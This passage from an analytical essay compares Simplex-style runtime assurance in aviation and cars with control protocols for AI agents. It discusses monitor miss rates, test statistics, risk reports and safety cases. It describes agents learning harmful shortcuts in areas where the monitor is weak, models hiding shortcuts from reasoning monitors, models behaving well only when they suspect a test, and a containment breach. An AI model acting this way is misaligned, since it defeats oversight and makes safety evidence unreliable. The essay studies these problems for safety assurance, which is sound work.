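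Of the 50 harmful changes that passed, 41 were to code the monitor evaluates poorly. After the component adapts, harmful changes become much rarer, but 82% of them are in this weak area, and the monitor's miss rate rises from 5% to about 34%. In the next 10,000 changes, the monitor blocks about 37 harmful changes, down by a factor of 26, and misses about 19, down by a factor of less than three.

Training still makes the agent safer in this example, but the company would greatly overestimate the improvement if it judged by the number of alarms. This can happen even if the agent isn't adversarial and has no information about the monitor. Training would make shortcuts in the weak area more common if a harmful shortcut earned more than about 2.4 times the reward of honest work whenever it passed the monitor.

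A model's written reasoning can change in a similar way. In a small training run that based rewards partly on this reasoning, the model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them, according to Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). A monitor that relied on the reasoning would then miss more shortcuts, even though nobody had changed the monitor.

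With Neural Simplex, fewer interventions are good evidence that the controller has improved, because the switching condition catches every unrecoverable command as long as its assumptions hold. If the monitor is fallible, however, fewer alarms could mean either that the agent is causing less harm or that its harmful actions are harder to detect. To tell which, the company needs a check that was not used in training, such as a detailed audit of a random sample of the actions that passed.

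### What has to be measured again

Neither kind of adaptation affects worst-case guarantees. Ray's theorem about gates covers every sequence of proposals, even if each proposal depends on the gate's earlier decisions. A gate that enforces a daily transfer limit will therefore do so however the agent responds. Retraining doesn't invalidate the proofs for the car's switching condition or the mail agent's clearance rule either. The rover's controller was updated nearly 71,000 times without needing a new safety proof.

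Engineers have to revisit a proof if a change affects one of its assumptions. A more powerful engine or a new calendar tool would require this, but learning to drive faster within the engine's existing limits would not.

A miss rate measures how a monitor performs against a particular agent's behaviour, so it can go out of date when either changes. The company should measure it again after retraining the agent, changing the monitor's model or threshold, or changing what the agent learns from a refusal. The same applies to a threshold certified by Ray's method, because retraining can change which harmful actions the agent proposes.

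Some statistical guarantees can still hold after the agent changes. With Baheri and Wei's bound, the company could retrain the agent without collecting new logs, but it would need new logs if the file system started to respond differently.

Simplex systems can also rely on measurements that expire, such as sensor error rates that engineers recorded before they retrained the controller.

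## What each architecture entitles its operator to claim

The operator of the car can claim that the car won't hit the wall, whoever is driving, as long as the speedometer is accurate, the brakes deliver 8 m/s², the engine can't exceed 3 m/s² and the monitor checks on time. A company that runs a control protocol on its billing agent has to argue from test results instead. It thinks catastrophic harm is unlikely because its monitor blocked 95% of the harmful changes in a test set and its red team got nothing catastrophic past the safeguards in a month of trying.

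Both claims have conditions, but an accident means something different for each. If the car hits the wall, either one of the listed conditions was false or the proof contains a mistake, and investigators can try to find out which. If the agent does serious damage, the company's claim may still have been reasonable, because the company claimed only that such damage was unlikely.

A newly discovered attack can weaken only the company's claim, because the car's proof already covers every command.

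### How aviation accepts a conditional guarantee

An aircraft manufacturer has to meet aviation's threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures. A Simplex proof rules out such failures only as long as its assumptions hold, so the manufacturer also has to show that the assumptions fail rarely enough to meet the threshold. For sensors and valves, it can use records of how often similar parts have broken. For software, regulators generally expect a suitable development process instead of a failure rate. The process, such as the one in the standard DO-178C, gets stricter as the consequences of a mistake get worse.

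A neural network doesn't fit that process well. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that a learned component has only its training examples, not the written specification that a conventional component has. Without a specification, engineers can't trace each requirement to the code that meets it.

Runtime assurance lets the manufacturer argue for the system without arguing for the network:

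1. List the failures that the system must never have.
2. Assume that the network may send any command its output channel allows.
3. Prove that the monitor and the fallback prevent the listed failures under every such command, given stated assumptions about the aircraft and its sensors.
4. Develop the monitor and the fallback to the strictest software standard, and show that the hardware and sensor assumptions fail no more than about once in a billion hours.

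ASTM's runtime assurance standard, F3269, describes an architecture for this argument, in which a monitor and one or more recovery functions limit what a complex function can do. A 2021 revision widened the standard's scope from unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general. The standard covers how to build and document such a system, but a manufacturer that follows it still has to convince the regulator about its own aircraft.

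The fourth step is harder if the network may be hostile. Suppose the network sends a dangerous command in one flight hour in 1,000, and the protection is broken in one hour in a million. If the two are independent, both happen in the same hour once in a billion hours, which meets the threshold. But a hostile network could send a dangerous command every hour, so the aircraft would crash whenever the protection broke, which is once in a million hours and a thousand times too often. To cover a hostile network, the protection alone has to meet the one-in-a-billion threshold, and the manufacturer can't count the network's good record towards it.

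Researchers are still working out what evidence regulators should accept. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposed combining simulations at several levels of detail before flight with monitoring during flight, based partly on reachability. NASA published *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues) in 2024. The National Academies committee found that many current safety standards don't directly address machine learning and that some forbid certain uses of it. Aviation therefore has an accepted form of argument and a published architecture, but no routine way to certify a learned controller.

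### Monitors, fallbacks and novelty

The National Academies committee looked at machine learning in systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, as of the end of 2024. It compared the 3% error rate of the best image classifier on a standard benchmark with one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times too high, and the committee concluded that existing machine learning methods can't close that gap alone. The rest of the system has to make up the difference, for instance with radar and lidar that still work when a camera fails.

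Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports on a webinar where committee member Thomas Dietterich said that designs need guardrails that detect when a mistake is likely and switch to a more reliable backup, which is close to a description of Simplex. He also said that machine learning researchers usually care about average accuracy, while safety engineers care about the worst case. George Pappas, the committee's chair, added that safety engineers make a system safe by restricting where it may operate, whereas machine learning researchers want models that work everywhere. The mail agent with its clearance rule follows the safety engineers' approach, and an agent with an unrestricted shell follows the machine learning researchers' approach.

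It is hard to know when to use such a backup. The committee wants each learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. It also wants a detector for when the system is outside its operating domain, so that a car approved only for dry motorways in daylight can be kept from driving in fog. Either detector will also make mistakes if it is itself a learned component.

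The National Academies report explains why a novelty detector can't be perfect. A network learns to represent only the features that its training required. If a new object differs from familiar ones in some other way, the network may represent it as familiar, and the detector won't flag it. For example, a detector trained only on upright lorries might not flag one lying on its side.

Engineers can estimate how often this happens by keeping some unusual objects out of the training data and testing the detector on them. But the estimate is valid only if those objects represent the unexpected ones the system will encounter in use, and the committee points out that nobody can test this beforehand. Estimates from a red team have the same problem, and it is worse with an adversarial model because the model chooses its own attacks.

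A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and gather more information as it approaches. This works because slowing down is usually safe and the object will be easier to identify from nearby. A reviewer who can't tell whether a code change is malicious can also wait, but waiting may not make the change any easier to judge.

The attackers the committee considered were mainly outsiders who alter a model's inputs, such as someone who slightly changes a picture of a school bus so that a network classifies it as an ostrich. In a separate note on AI safety, the committee limits the report to physical harm to people or property. It leaves out wider concerns such as privacy, fairness and economic inequality, though it accepts that they deserve urgent attention. The note doesn't mention models that might work against their operators. The committee also did not focus on purely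 digital systems such as chatbots. Its findings support using monitors and fallbacks around unreliable components, but they can't establish whether the same evidence would be enough for a hostile component.

The National Academies report also judges that engineers can't feasibly scale existing verification methods to foundation models, so a company making claims about such a model relies largely on tests.

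### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The 1,050 harmless episodes in Baheri and Wei's language model test would support a limit of about 0.29%, if they were independent and typical of real use.

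The engineer needs about three billion trials without a failure to support a limit of one in a billion. A single failure would raise that number to about 4.7 billion.

The organisation whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would need 82 years to accumulate three billion actions. A month without a harmful action would give it three million, enough to support an upper limit of one harmful action per million, but at that rate it could still expect one every ten days. Somebody would also have to check all three million actions reliably, because a harmful action that nobody notices counts as a pass.

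These figures assume that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, but an adversarial model might not. Suppose a model causes harm at every real opportunity but behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and only one test in 10,000 fools it. Over 3,000 tests, the developer has a 26% chance of catching it at least once. In the other 74% of cases, the developer would see no failures and could report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the rate in real use would be 100%. Running more tests of the same quality would raise the chance of catching the model only slowly, and wouldn't help at all if the model recognised every test.

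Simplex engineers face the same arithmetic when they test the safety components, but those components can't recognise a test. The engineers also don't have to measure how often the untrusted controller misbehaves, a rate that an adversary can control.

A company can avoid part of the problem by auditing real work instead of staged tests. If it picks 3,000 of the agent's past actions at random and auditors find nothing harmful, it can conclude that at most about 0.1% of the actions in that period were harmful. This holds even for a hostile agent, if the agent couldn't predict which actions would be picked and the auditors can recognise harm. But at 100,000 actions a day, 0.1% is 100 harmful actions a day, and the audit would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic one. The audit also gives no assurance about next month, when the agent might behave differently.

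A score depends on who wrote the test, even when the model isn't hostile. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's November 2026 advice that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company warned that results can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice.

### METR's review of a developer's argument

Anthropic's risk reports show what a developer claims when it has no proof. The first, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report put the risk at "low", arguing separately that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all situations without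 the company knowing. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent catastrophic harm.

Control exists for the case in which a model is misaligned everywhere without its developer's knowledge. The argument's claim about the safeguards is weakest in that case, so the overall conclusion depends heavily on the claims that the models lack the ability or the aims to cause a catastrophe.

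Anthropic supports its claim about unknown misalignment with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. Several moderate lines of evidence can add up to a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. But if a model can hide its aims from an assessment, earlier models might have done so too, in which case those two lines would fail together. Anthropic acknowledges related limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may recognise evaluations more often, and may change suddenly as they grow.

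In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

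A reviewer can therefore accept a developer's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. This matters when the next model arrives, because a claim based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more access to non-public data for a later assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An aviation regulator with similarly mixed findings could withhold a certificate until the manufacturer supplied better evidence, while METR can only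 publish its opinion.

### Developers' assurance cases

Many industries present these arguments in an assurance case, often called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about how to write one for frontier AI as nascent. For autonomous products such as self-driving cars, the standard UL 4600 already requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. An assurance case can contain a Simplex proof, a set of red-team results or both, so the format alone doesn't show how strong the argument is.

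OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft manufacturer can reuse most of its argument when it changes an engine, but a developer whose new model has unexpected abilities may have to reconsider each of its old assumptions.

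The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning training, not the use of finished models, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Some of them address weaknesses in test evidence. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. They should keep records of the agent's actions where nobody can alter them, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that grades it, so that training doesn't teach the model to write reasoning that looks harmless.

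By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider. A model must also pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These reviews are internal, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy an outside regulator.

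Writing the assumptions down helps even when they turn out to be wrong. After the incident that led to its September pause, OpenAI could identify the assumption that had failed, which was that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and repair the containment without guessing what the argument had depended on. But the incident also shows that an assumption in an assurance case may be only an expectation about how the safeguards will perform against the model, which is much less reliable than a limit on an engine's acceleration.

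An assurance case also needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. The National Academies committee treats this as a social decision involving engineers, companies, regulators and the public, and aviation's threshold of one in a billion came from such a decision. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. They want the test at the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have.
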